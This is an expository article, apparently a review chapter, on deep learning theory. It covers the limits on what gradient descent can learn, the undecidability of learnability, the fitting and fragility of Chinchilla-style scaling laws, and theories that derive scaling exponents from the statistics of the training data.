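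The bound is weak for five bits out of 50. Its last factor is about 0.026 even with an infinite batch, so the bound allows perfect accuracy once J is about nineteen times σ. Gradient descent can learn such parities if the network has one input for each of the 2,118,760 candidate products. The theory is about how the number of candidates grows with the number of bits, n. If the subset always has five bits, the number of candidates grows roughly as n⁵, which counts as manageable. If the subset has half the bits, there are about 126 trillion candidates for 50 bits and about 10²⁹ for 100. Abbe and Sandon proved that noisy full-batch gradient descent can learn random k-bit parities efficiently only if k stays bounded as n grows.

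The noise also matters, even when it is far too small to disturb the labels. Without it, a carefully arranged network could amplify tiny differences in the gradient until they determined the outcome.

SGD avoids this limitation because a single example carries detail that averaging destroys. The construction turns the network into a computer. Some parts carry out calculations and are arranged so that training doesn't change them. Other parts serve as memory, and the network controls the gradient so that each update writes the intended values into chosen weights. When the network already predicts an example correctly, the gradient is zero and nothing can be written, so the stored data would become a biased sample. Abbe and Sandon added random bits to the input to prevent this.

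SGD with ordinary starting weights is another matter. As an illustration, Abbe and Sandon drew images of a 13 × 13 grid in which each square was black with probability ½, and labelled each image by whether the number of black squares was even or odd. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units on 1,000 images, starting from random weights. It fitted the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Yet 1,000 examples are more than enough to solve for 169 unknowns by linear equations. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that no efficient run of gradient descent or SGD from random weights can learn parities of this general kind, but they have not proved it. (Parities of a few bits are a different case, and researchers use them to study how a network acquires an ability over time.)

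The question of what SGD can learn therefore has no informative general answer. If the starting weights can be chosen freely, SGD can learn whatever any efficient method can learn, and any proof that it fails at a task has to restrict the weights, the noise or the updates. But nobody trains networks with a learning algorithm built into their starting weights, and Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to do so. Their theorems do not show that any ordinary training run is unpredictable.

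They also doubt that low cross-predictability is typical of images and sounds. The objects in a photograph correlate with whether the scene is outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random weights is likely to compute something slightly correlated with that pixel, and training can build on that correlation. The argument is informal, but it fits the success of deep learning on photographs and its failure on the grids.

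Another of their examples shows how the choice of training examples can change a problem. Suppose a network has to judge whether a sum is correct without knowing which symbol stands for which digit. If the inputs are random and show only one digit of the answer, the task has low cross-predictability and should be about as hard as parity. If the inputs show the whole answer, random sums would almost never be correct, so a useful training set has to include many more correct sums than chance would produce. Choosing those sums depends on which symbol stands for which digit, so the theorem no longer applies.

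### Undecidability and irreducibility

Some results seem to rule out prediction altogether. Caro (2021) proved in *Undecidability of Learnability* that no algorithm can decide, for every class of functions, whether the class is learnable. Here, a class is learnable if, with enough examples, a learner can almost certainly get close to the best function in it, whatever the distribution of the data.

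One of Caro's constructions starts from a formal system of mathematics that includes arithmetic, and lists all pairs of statements that the system can prove. Each function in the class to be learned assigns 0 or 1 to every pair, but may assign 1 only if the two statements contradict each other. If the system is consistent, no pair is contradictory, so the class contains only the function that is zero everywhere, and there is nothing to learn. If the system is inconsistent, it can prove anything, so infinitely many pairs are contradictory. The functions can label any number of these pairs in every possible way, so no amount of data determines the remaining labels. The class is therefore learnable exactly if the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. A similar construction uses the halting problem, the question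 of whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can answer in general.

This limits general criteria for learnability, but it does not apply to actual networks, because the constructions need infinite classes of functions. A network with N parameters stored in 16 bits each can represent at most 2^(16N) functions, and every finite class is learnable in Caro's sense. This guarantee is of little use to a developer, since it may require impractically many examples and does not establish whether SGD would find the right function.

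A process is computationally irreducible if finding its outcome takes at least as much work as running it. If training is irreducible, the only way to know what a network will learn is to train it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram coined the term and applied the idea to machine learning in 2024.

There is some reason to think that training is irreducible, meaning that its result cannot be predicted with much less computation than the training itself takes. Abbe and Sandon proved that SGD can carry out any efficient learning method in a suitably built network. A shortcut that worked for every network would therefore speed up all of those methods, and there is little reason to expect that one exists. The central flow also takes more computation than the training it describes. But a shortcut could still exist for ordinary networks on ordinary data, and nobody has proved that those training runs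 are irreducible. Even if they are, some of their coarse properties could still be predictable, just as engineers can use the Reynolds number to predict whether a flow will be turbulent without solving for the flow exactly.

### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues expect a theory they call "learning mechanics", which they want to predict coarse statistics of typical runs rather than give worst-case guarantees. Such a theory would not have to overcome the results on universality and undecidability, because those results concern worst cases.

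The first four of their five lines of evidence are solvable cases (such as the kernel approximation), limits (such as infinite width), simple laws for quantities such as the loss and the curvature, and methods such as μP that separate the effects of hyperparameters. Hyperparameters also follow other simple rules. For example, doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves the path of SGD nearly unchanged if the network sees the same total number of examples.

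The fifth line, universality, bears most directly on the role of data. Different networks often arrive at similar solutions. For example, two diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, can turn the same starting noise into nearly identical images even when their architectures differ. Researchers can partly explain this by assuming that the networks favour local patterns and adapt to geometric structure, and these assumptions lead to accurate quantitative predictions of what the models do. There are also signs that models trained on different kinds of data converge. As language models improve, their internal representations become more similar to those of vision models.

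Simon and colleagues suggest that the common cause may be structure in the data. For example, word frequencies in many languages follow a power law, as do certain statistics of natural images and sounds. If networks mostly reflect such structure, the choice of architecture matters less, and a theory could start from a few properties of the data. Several theories of the scaling exponent start this way. Simon and colleagues also list as an open question what the full set of properties would be.

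The evidence for convergence is uneven. Simon and colleagues report recent work in which the apparent convergence depended crucially on how researchers measured similarity, and they say that nobody yet knows how widely it holds. If networks do converge, researchers could study one and apply the findings to others, but they would still have to train the first one to find out what they all learn.

Simon and colleagues also answer several sceptical objections. Some sceptics complain that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that the practical success of deep learning is recent, that some phenomena appeared only with the last few years of scaling, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to mature. They accept that a first-principles theory of large language models is a long way off, but point out that partial theories such as μP are already useful. Other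 sceptics say that the real need is for a theory of data. Simon and colleagues think that a theory of data and a theory of deep learning are both necessary, which concedes a good deal, since the theory of data is much less developed. They also expect human researchers working with AI to make the breakthroughs, rather than AI alone.

I think the reply about partial theories is the strongest of these because it rests on things developers already use, while the others are reasons to be patient.

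### Reservations

Nguyen (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more cautious in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. He agrees that code and mathematics specify a network completely, and he counts scaling laws and the transfer of learning rates as predictive successes. His reservations are about the state of the field rather than the programme of Simon and colleagues, which he mentions only in passing.

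Most regularities in deep learning hold only in settings close to those where people found them, unlike the law of gravity, which describes both falling objects on Earth and the Moon's orbit. Researchers have no generally reliable way to tell when an input is too different from the training data for a network to handle. They also cannot predict when changes to an image that are too small for a person to see will make a network misclassify it.

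Nguyen also doubts that deep learning divides neatly into levels, as mature sciences do. Chemists can usually study molecules without considering what happens inside the nucleus. But when a network behaves oddly, researchers often can't tell whether to look for the cause in single units, the interaction of layers, the training rule or the data. Several explanations may fit the same behaviour, and researchers often propose them only after seeing it. Simon and colleagues hope that the physics, biology and psychology of networks will support one another, but this assumes the division into levels that Nguyen doubts.

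He also says some networks may have no short description that a person could understand. That would make it much harder to explain them, but it would be less of an obstacle to predicting their average loss, which doesn't require knowing what the units represent.

Knowing that the training data are structured is not enough to predict what a network will learn from them. Image classifiers, for example, recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach, because most of the cows in their training photographs stood on grass. The association between cows and grass is simple, present in the data and useful for lowering the loss, so a bias towards simple functions does not exclude it, and different networks could all converge on it. To predict the mistake, someone would have had to think of checking how many training photographs showed cows on beaches, and to find that very few did.

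## Extending loss curves from small models to large ones

The average loss over a large body of text is much easier to predict than a specific mistake, such as one about cows on beaches. Developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their final losses and extend it to the size they plan to build. They rely on this because a large model usually costs too much to train more than once. The forecasts tend to be good for models close in size to the ones measured, but they can be badly wrong for much larger models, even when the curve passes through every measured point.

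### A formula with five constants

Most researchers use a formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) popularised in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, N is the number of parameters and E is the irreducible loss, while D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the extra loss a network of limited size would have even with perfect training. The third is the extra loss from taking a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

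To find the five constants, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Each run gave one N, one D and one final loss. They then searched for the constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. They compared the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, so that relative errors count, and penalised large errors less severely than squaring would, so that a few unusual runs would not dominate the fit. The search moves downhill, much as training does, and can get stuck in a poor local minimum, so they ran it from 4,500 starting points and kept the best result.

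Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later refitted the formula to data from the same runs and obtained

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

### Splitting a budget between size and data

For each token, the forward pass uses every parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, so a whole training run takes roughly C = 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If C is fixed, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens.

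Suppose a developer raises N by 1% and lowers D by 1%. The size term then shrinks by about α per cent, while the data term grows by about β per cent. At the best split, the two changes cancel:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Together with C = 6ND, this means that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of the budget C. In Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, α and β are nearly equal, and N grows as C^0.51.

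Hoffmann and colleagues tested this kind of advice on Gopher, a model from their own company, DeepMind, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. In the refitted formula, Gopher's size term is 0.05 and its data term 0.13, so the model was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. The best use of the same computing budget would be about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. They trained a similar model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its two terms are about 0.08 each, so the reducible loss falls from 0.18 to 0.16. When tested, Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of texts. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that some of this advantage may be spurious, because four times as much training text is more likely to include the test passages.

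At the best split, the reducible loss falls in proportion to C^−0.18, so halving it takes about fifty times the compute. Because the curve is so flat, a small error in the predicted loss can mean a very large error in the predicted compute needed to reach it.

### Opposite advice from two sets of power laws

Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had given developers very different advice in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss followed power laws over many orders of magnitude. For a model with N parameters and ample data, they gave the loss as L = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. The formula has no irreducible term, although they noted that the curve must eventually flatten.

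They advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. With a thousand times the compute, a developer following this advice would train a model 155 times as large on 6.5 times as much text. Under equal scaling, both would be about 32 times as large. Many developers followed the 2020 advice, and models with 175, 280 and 530 billion parameters were each trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the smallest of these should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens.

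Both groups had smooth curves that fitted their own runs well, so a good fit did not guarantee good advice. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule explained the difference between their results. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used a schedule of the same length for every model. The loss partway through such a schedule is higher than it would be at the end of a shorter run with its own schedule, so it understates what a model can learn from less text.

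Later work points to other causes of the disagreement. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), Porian and colleagues (2024) traced it to choices such as how to count parameters, how long to spend raising the learning rate at the start of a run, and whether to tune hyperparameters separately for each model size. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) also examined the parameter count.

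Every language model has a table with a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and Kaplan and colleagues left this table out of their parameter count, N. With their vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a model with two layers of width 64 would have 3.2 million parameters in the table and only about 0.1 million in the layers, so including the table multiplies N by more than thirty. In a model with sixteen layers of width 1,024, including it increases N by only about a quarter. Including the table therefore shifts small models much further along the horizontal axis than large ones, which changes the slope.

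### The forecast for GPT-4

The best-known success of this method is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a curve of the form L = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is compute, c is the irreducible loss and b is negative. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained the same way as GPT-4 but with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss was very close to the prediction. OpenAI measured the loss on its own program code, which was not in the training data.

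This was a real prediction, extrapolated from much smaller models. But OpenAI did not publish the model's size or the amount of compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the fit. Companies also have more reason to publish a forecast that worked than one that failed, and one success is not enough to estimate an error rate. Using the same methods at every size probably helped, since differences in method had made the Kaplan and Hoffmann laws disagree.

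### Two fits to the same runs

The original constants from 2022 show how fragile a forecast can be. Before rounding, Hoffmann and colleagues' fit was

L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data. They recovered 245 runs from a published chart by measuring the position of each point and converting its colour into a loss, which is accurate to about 0.01. They left out five outliers and fitted the same formula to the rest. The two versions give the following losses:

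| Parameters | Tokens | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.531 | 2.530 | 0.001 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.974 | 0.053 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.795 | 1.878 | 0.083 |

For a model in the middle of the measured range, the choice of fit makes no difference. For a model with 10¹² parameters and 2 × 10¹³ training tokens, the two fits' predictions differ by 0.083. That is only about 4% of the loss, but most of the loss is irreducible. The reducible part is 0.101 in the original fit (0.035 from size and 0.067 from data) and 0.061 in the new one (0.032 and 0.028), with small discrepancies in the sums due to rounding. The difference is therefore larger than all the improvement this model could still make under the new fit. The original fit predicts a loss of 1.795 for this model, which no model of any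 size could reach under the new fit, whose irreducible loss is 1.817.

The main cause was a small mistake in the search for the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the search program stopped before it reached the minimum, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The program had failed to fit a model with five parameters, but the curve still looked reasonable. One warning sign was that the published uncertainty was far too small. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would take about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had done fewer than 500.

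The advice about how to split a compute budget survived. With the original constants, the best model for Gopher's budget would have only 40 billion parameters. But Hoffmann and colleagues had also estimated the split in two other ways that relied more directly on the runs, and got exponents of 0.50 and 0.49. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in various ways and found that its guidance held up. The predicted loss is less reliable because it depends directly on E, which no run measures. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of their own E at 0.03, which is half the reducible loss left to the trillion-parameter model.

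### Many curves through the same points

Correcting the search does not remove the ambiguity, because quite different constants can fit the same runs almost equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the five-constant formula in the standard way to each of four sets of training runs from the literature. They then looked for other constants that fitted the runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. For a given target loss, the most pessimistic curve required between 14 and 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic one, depending on the set of runs.

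Some of this spread came from poor searching, which left the standard fits with errors 2% to 180% above the smallest possible error. A perfect search would not have removed the rest. On an artificial set of runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit but implied amounts of compute that differed 75-fold. Predicted losses vary less because the curves are so flat. If the reducible loss falls as C^−0.18, a 14-fold difference in compute changes the reducible loss by a factor of only 1.6.

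One proposal is to report the whole range of predictions instead of a single curve. The algorithm divides the possible constants into boxes. After a change of variables, raising any constant can only raise the predicted losses of the measured runs, so two opposite corners of a box give upper and lower limits on the losses predicted by all constants inside it. If even the most favourable combination of these limits fits worse than the best curve found so far, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise, it splits the box and continues. A related search gives guaranteed upper and lower limits on the loss predicted at a larger size by all constants that fit nearly as well as the best. The guarantee assumes that the formula is right. In *Skaling* (2026), a formula that combines features of the Kaplan and Hoffmann laws mostly extrapolated better than Hoffmann's.

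### How small can the small models be?

Forecasting a large model's loss with little compute requires fitting scaling laws to small models, but many researchers had come to distrust laws fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues argue that these small models do follow scaling laws and that earlier researchers had not tuned them well enough to see it.

Lourie and colleagues trained transformers of seven sizes, from 4 million to 268 million parameters, on web text. At each size they drew settings for seven hyperparameters at random, including the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of weight decay. They tried more than 800 configurations at each size up to 34 million parameters, 128 each at 67 and 134 million, and 64 at 268 million. They fitted the law on models of 4 to 34 million parameters, using only the best loss for each combination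 of model size and amount of data. They used the next two sizes to make decisions about the method and kept the largest for the final test.

They then repeated the fit using fewer configurations. With 4 per size, they saw no law, and with 16 they still could not fit one reliably. A law appeared with 64 but extrapolated poorly. With 256, it accurately predicted the losses of the 268-million-parameter models. Other choices mattered less for whether a law appeared. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. Lowering the learning rate at the end of each run reduced the forecast error by 98%, but the law was recognisable without this step.

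Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 72% chance of all missing that range at the smaller size and a 27% chance at the larger. With too few tries, the small models' losses come out too high by irregular amounts, which can hide the scaling law or make the curve look steeper than it is. Lourie and colleagues also estimated that the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter near the best setting fell towards one as models grew. They caution that μP or another way of setting up the network might change the pattern.

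The search takes less compute than one might expect. If the data grows in proportion to the model, compute grows with the square of the model's size, so a single run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

But the successful forecast covered only a factor of eight in model size, from 34 million to 268 million parameters. When Lourie and colleagues fitted separate laws to independent samples of their small runs, the curves agreed near the data and diverged further out. The reason is again E, the irreducible loss. Small models are still far above it, so their results contain little information about where the curve will level off, and a forecast for a very large model depends almost entirely on that level.

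This can reverse a practical decision. Transformers contain normalisation steps that keep the numbers inside the network at a steady size, and designers can place these steps before or after the main operations of each layer. Lourie and colleagues fitted a law to each design. Placing the steps before was better over the sizes they tested. When each design had its own E, the extended curves crossed and the other design became better at larger sizes, but when the two shared one E, the curves did not cross. The runs alone cannot determine which assumption is right, and Lourie and colleagues recommend trusting the comparison only near the measured sizes.

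### Changing the optimiser

Scaling laws fitted with one optimiser (training rule) do not carry over unchanged to another. Most scaling studies have used AdamW, a variant of Adam. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW with four newer optimisers, including Muon and SOAP, in more than 250 training runs. The runs covered two families of language models, each trained on its own dataset, with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

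Fitting a separate five-constant law to each optimiser worked poorly because the constants changed wildly when the fit was repeated with one run left out at a time. For AdamW, A was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612. Over a limited range of sizes, a larger A and a larger α nearly cancel, so different constants gave similar curves. Differences between two optimisers' fitted exponents would therefore be mostly noise.

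Volkova and colleagues therefore kept AdamW's five constants for every optimiser and added two factors:

L = E + A/(ρ_N N)^α + B/(ρ_D D)^β

An optimiser with ρ_D = 2 gets as much out of each token as AdamW does out of two. The size factor, ρ_N, stayed between 0.95 and 1.02, so the optimiser mainly affected data efficiency. For Muon, ρ_D was 2.08 in one family of models and 1.41 in the other, and for SOAP it was 2.57 and 1.75. With AdamW's fitted β of 0.38, a ρ_D of 2.08 shrinks the data term by about a quarter at every scale, which lowers the curve without changing its exponent.

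This law has only two adjustable numbers per optimiser, so it fits the measured runs less closely than separate laws with five constants each, but it extrapolates better. Fitted to models below a billion parameters, it predicted the losses at 1.5 billion with less than half the error of the separate laws. The factors differed so much between the two families that they cannot be fixed properties of the optimisers. They also don't account for how long each step takes. SOAP's advantage in the first family fell from 2.57 to 1.44 when measured by running time instead of tokens.

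### When the law has to be measured again

The constants of a scaling law depend on the data, vocabulary, architecture and training recipe. Kaplan and colleagues warned that some of theirs had no fundamental meaning because they depended on how the text was split into tokens. The best way to divide a compute budget between model size and training data carries over better than the constants do. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion on two further datasets, one of web text and one of code. But Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues (2024) in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality data.

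Hoffmann and colleagues also saw the best model size begin to fall below a straight line at their largest budgets, and warned that they might still be overestimating it. A fitted formula cannot show whether this bend will continue, because the fitting procedure does not explain why the line should be straight. It does not explain the exponents either. The search returned 0.35 for model size because that value matched the runs, and it would have returned 0.2 or 0.6 if the runs had matched those instead. Until a theory can derive the exponents from the data, a developer who changes the data has to train another series of small models to find the new curve.

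## Deriving the loss curve from the structure of the data

Several theories derive the scaling exponent from properties of the training data, but most assume data much simpler than text. One theory from February 2026 predicts an exponent for two collections of real text, and the losses of trained models roughly agree with it. However, this theory covers only the effect of adding data and was tested only in small experiments.

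### Adding up a long tail

Two of the simplest theories share one piece of mathematics. Suppose a network can learn a long list of things from its data, and the k-th thing on the list lowers the loss by an amount proportional to k^−(1+s). Once the network has learned the first n, the loss it could still remove is the sum of the remaining amounts:

(n+1)^−(1+s) + (n+2)^−(1+s) + … ≈ n^−s / s

The reducible loss therefore follows a power law in n, and the exponent s depends only on how quickly the amounts shrink. Turning this into a scaling law also requires specifying what the things are and how many of them a network learns from a given number of parameters or examples.

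In kernel regression, which describes very wide networks with frozen features, the things to be learned are patterns in the inputs. The kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and each kernel has its own list of patterns, ordered from strong to weak. For photographs, the strong patterns tend to be broad differences in brightness and the weak ones fine detail. The correct answers are a weighted sum of these patterns. D training examples give D equations, enough to determine about D weights, so the number of patterns learned, n, is roughly D and the loss falls as D^−s. If s is 0.5, ten times as much data leaves 32% of the reducible loss.

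This calculation assumes that the answers contain no noise and that the strengths of the patterns, known as the spectrum, fall off quickly enough. If they fall off too slowly, errors in the patterns already learned shrink more slowly than the rest and set the exponent instead. Either way, the exponent comes from rates of decay that researchers can compute from the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, cite many studies in which a power law in the data causes the power law in the loss of a linear or kernel method. They also point out that these methods, which usually minimise squared error, differ greatly from next-token prediction. A language model changes its features as it trains, so it has no fixed list of patterns to learn.

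### Data on a surface

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes a geometric explanation of the loss curve. A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space, but most points in that space look like noise. Real photographs occupy a small part of it, and one could describe them with far fewer numbers, such as the camera angle and the position of the light. The paper assumes that the data lie on a surface with d dimensions and that the network has to learn a smooth function on that surface.

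With N parameters, a network can divide the surface into about N patches and approximate the function by a flat piece in each. (A network of ReLU units computes exactly this kind of patchwork.) The width of a patch is then proportional to N^−1/d. The error of a flat approximation grows with the square of the width, and the loss grows with the square of the error, so

reducible loss ∝ (N^−1/d)⁴ = N^−4/d

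In ten dimensions, halving the width of every patch takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many parameters and divides the reducible loss by 16. The exponent gets smaller as the number of dimensions in the data grows.

Under this theory, the size exponent of 0.35 in Besiroglu and colleagues' refit would mean that text has about 11 dimensions, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076 would mean about 53. Choosing between these estimates requires an independent measurement of d. It is also unclear what the surface would be for text, because sequences of separate tokens have no obvious surface, as Barkeshli and colleagues note. The explanation therefore does not seem to apply to the artificial sequences they studied.

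### Skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the sum over a long tail to knowledge and skills. It assumes that what a model learns comes in separate units, called quanta, such as a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. A model has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The k-th quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(1+α). If each prediction depends on a single quantum, and learning that quantum always lowers the loss by the same amount, a model that has learned the first n quanta has a reducible loss proportional to n^−α.

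To get the size exponent, suppose every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. Then n is proportional to N, and the reducible loss falls as N^−α. For data, suppose a model learns a quantum only if the training set contains at least τ examples that use it. Among D examples, the n-th quantum comes up about D × n^−(1+α) times, apart from a constant factor. Setting this equal to τ gives the last quantum that the model can learn:

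n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)), so reducible loss ∝ D^(−α/(1+α))

The data exponent is therefore smaller than the size exponent. If α = 0.5 and a quantum needs 100 examples, the hundredth quantum helps with about one prediction in 2,600, so learning it takes 261,000 examples. The ten-thousandth helps with one in 2.6 million and takes 261 million examples. Learning the first ten thousand quanta instead of the first hundred lowers the share of predictions the model gets wrong because it lacks a quantum from about 8% to 0.8%. This takes a hundred times as many parameters but a thousand times as much data, because later quanta are rarer and the model has to read more text to find enough examples of each.

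Michaud and colleagues checked the calculation on an artificial task made of 500 parity problems, each on a different set of three bits. The kth most common problem appeared with frequency proportional to k^−1.4. The predicted exponents were 0.4 for network size and 0.29 for the amount of data, and the networks' loss roughly followed both. The networks learned each problem quite suddenly, but the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly.

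It is harder to check the theory on language models because nobody has a list of their quanta. Michaud and colleagues tried to find some with Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and computed the gradient of the loss for each. Tokens with similar gradients probably rely on the same part of the network, so they grouped them together. Many of the groups made sense, and one consisted of continuing a sequence of numbers. In a ranking by size, the groups shrank roughly as k^−1.24. The losses of the six smallest Pythia models implied k^−1.08, since their size exponent was 0.083. (Michaud and colleagues left out the largest model because its loss did not fit the curve.)

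The two values agree within the uncertainty, which Michaud and colleagues put at 0.2 or more, but the groups would have been compatible with any size exponent between about 0.04 and 0.44. The loss on most individual tokens also improved at several model sizes instead of dropping at one. Either most predictions depend on many quanta, or what models learn does not come in separate units. Michaud and colleagues say the assumption that it does is probably their riskiest. They also treat size and data as independent limits, although in practice a larger network learns more from the same text.

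Published scaling laws offer another test, because the theory links the exponent for model size to the exponent for data. Besiroglu and colleagues, who corrected an earlier fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, measured a size exponent of 0.35. From this the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.35/1.35, or 0.26, but they measured 0.37. The theory matched the original fit better, predicting 0.25 where the measured value was 0.28. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the quanta model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with the number of training steps, and suggests that the training rule may be responsible. Some optimisers, including close relatives of Adam, take steps that depend little on the size of the gradient, which speeds up the learning of rare skills. If the time needed to learn n skills grows in proportion to n, the exponents for size and training steps are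 equal, which is closer to what researchers have measured.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) combines the surface and the quanta in one model. In this model, the size exponent can depend on whether α is larger or smaller than a constant divided by the dimension of the data. When the dimension is low enough, the function within each quantum is easy to approximate, and Michaud and colleagues' result follows as a special case. Networks in this model learn the quanta gradually and in parallel.

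### From pairs of tokens to an exponent

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive an exponent from two measurable properties of text. They propose that more data allows a model to use more context. In "the fisherman mended his net", the word "his" gives little indication of what comes next, whereas "fisherman" makes "net" much more likely. But a model can only learn this link if its training text contains enough examples to distinguish it from chance.

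The derivation starts with correlations between pairs of tokens. For two tokens a and b at a distance of n positions, the correlation is

C(n) = probability of a followed by b after n positions − (probability of a) × (probability of b)

It is zero if the two tokens are unrelated. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens there are about 67 million such pairs, and Cagnetta and colleagues summarise the whole table by its largest singular value, which measures the strongest link between the two positions. In the texts they studied, this number falls with distance roughly as n^−β. (This β has nothing to do with the data exponent of the same name in the scaling law.)

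A training set gives only an estimate of each correlation. The error of an estimated frequency shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. For instance, the share of heads in 100 coin tosses is typically off by 5 percentage points, and in 10,000 tosses by half a point. With D training tokens, the noise is therefore proportional to D^−½, and the correlation at distance n stands out from it only if

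n^−β > c × D^−½

for some constant c. Solving for n gives the longest distance at which the model can learn anything from the correlations, so the usable context grows as D^(1/2β).

The second property is how much context helps. Let H(n) be the loss of a perfect predictor that sees only the last n tokens. This is the entropy of the next token given those n, and it falls towards the irreducible loss E as n grows. Cagnetta and colleagues assume another power law, H(n) − E ∝ n^−γ. If the model makes good use of the context available to it, its loss is close to H(n) at the usable context. Putting the two power laws together gives

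reducible loss ∝ (D^(1/2β))^−γ = D^(−γ/2β)

They measured β and γ in TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of correlations, β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Decay of entropy, γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 | 0.141 |
| Growth of usable context with ten times the data | 3.7-fold | 3.4-fold |
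| Reducible loss left after ten times the data | 65% | 72% |
| Extra data needed to halve the reducible loss | about 40-fold | about 140-fold |

Correlations fade at similar rates in the two collections. The main difference is that extra context lowers the entropy faster in the children's stories, so the loss falls faster too.

The result depends on the model learning quickly within its usable context. If its errors there shrink only as D^−δ, the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues checked this condition by measuring the errors in predictions based on twelve or fewer tokens. At every context length, the errors shrank faster than the predicted overall loss, as the theory requires. They expect the condition to fail for shallow networks, kernel methods and tables of word counts, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with length and these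 methods cannot learn them fast enough.

### How well the prediction holds up

Cagnetta and colleagues trained separate models on different amounts of text, tuning the hyperparameters each time. Most were GPT-2-style transformers with about 98 million parameters. On WikiText they also tried models of up to 600 million parameters, to make sure that the amount of data limited the loss.

For WikiText, the predicted exponent is 0.116 to 0.166, including the margin of error. The exponent measured over all eight dataset sizes was 0.147 to 0.161, within that range. For TinyStories, the prediction is 0.172 to 0.198, and the five smallest datasets gave 0.177 to 0.195. Including larger datasets lowered the measured exponent, and over all twelve it was 0.149 to 0.175, which barely overlaps with the prediction. The theory predicts a slowdown once the usable context approaches the longest one the model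 accepts, so the drift is not necessarily a failure of the theory, but the agreement for TinyStories depends on how many of the larger datasets are included.

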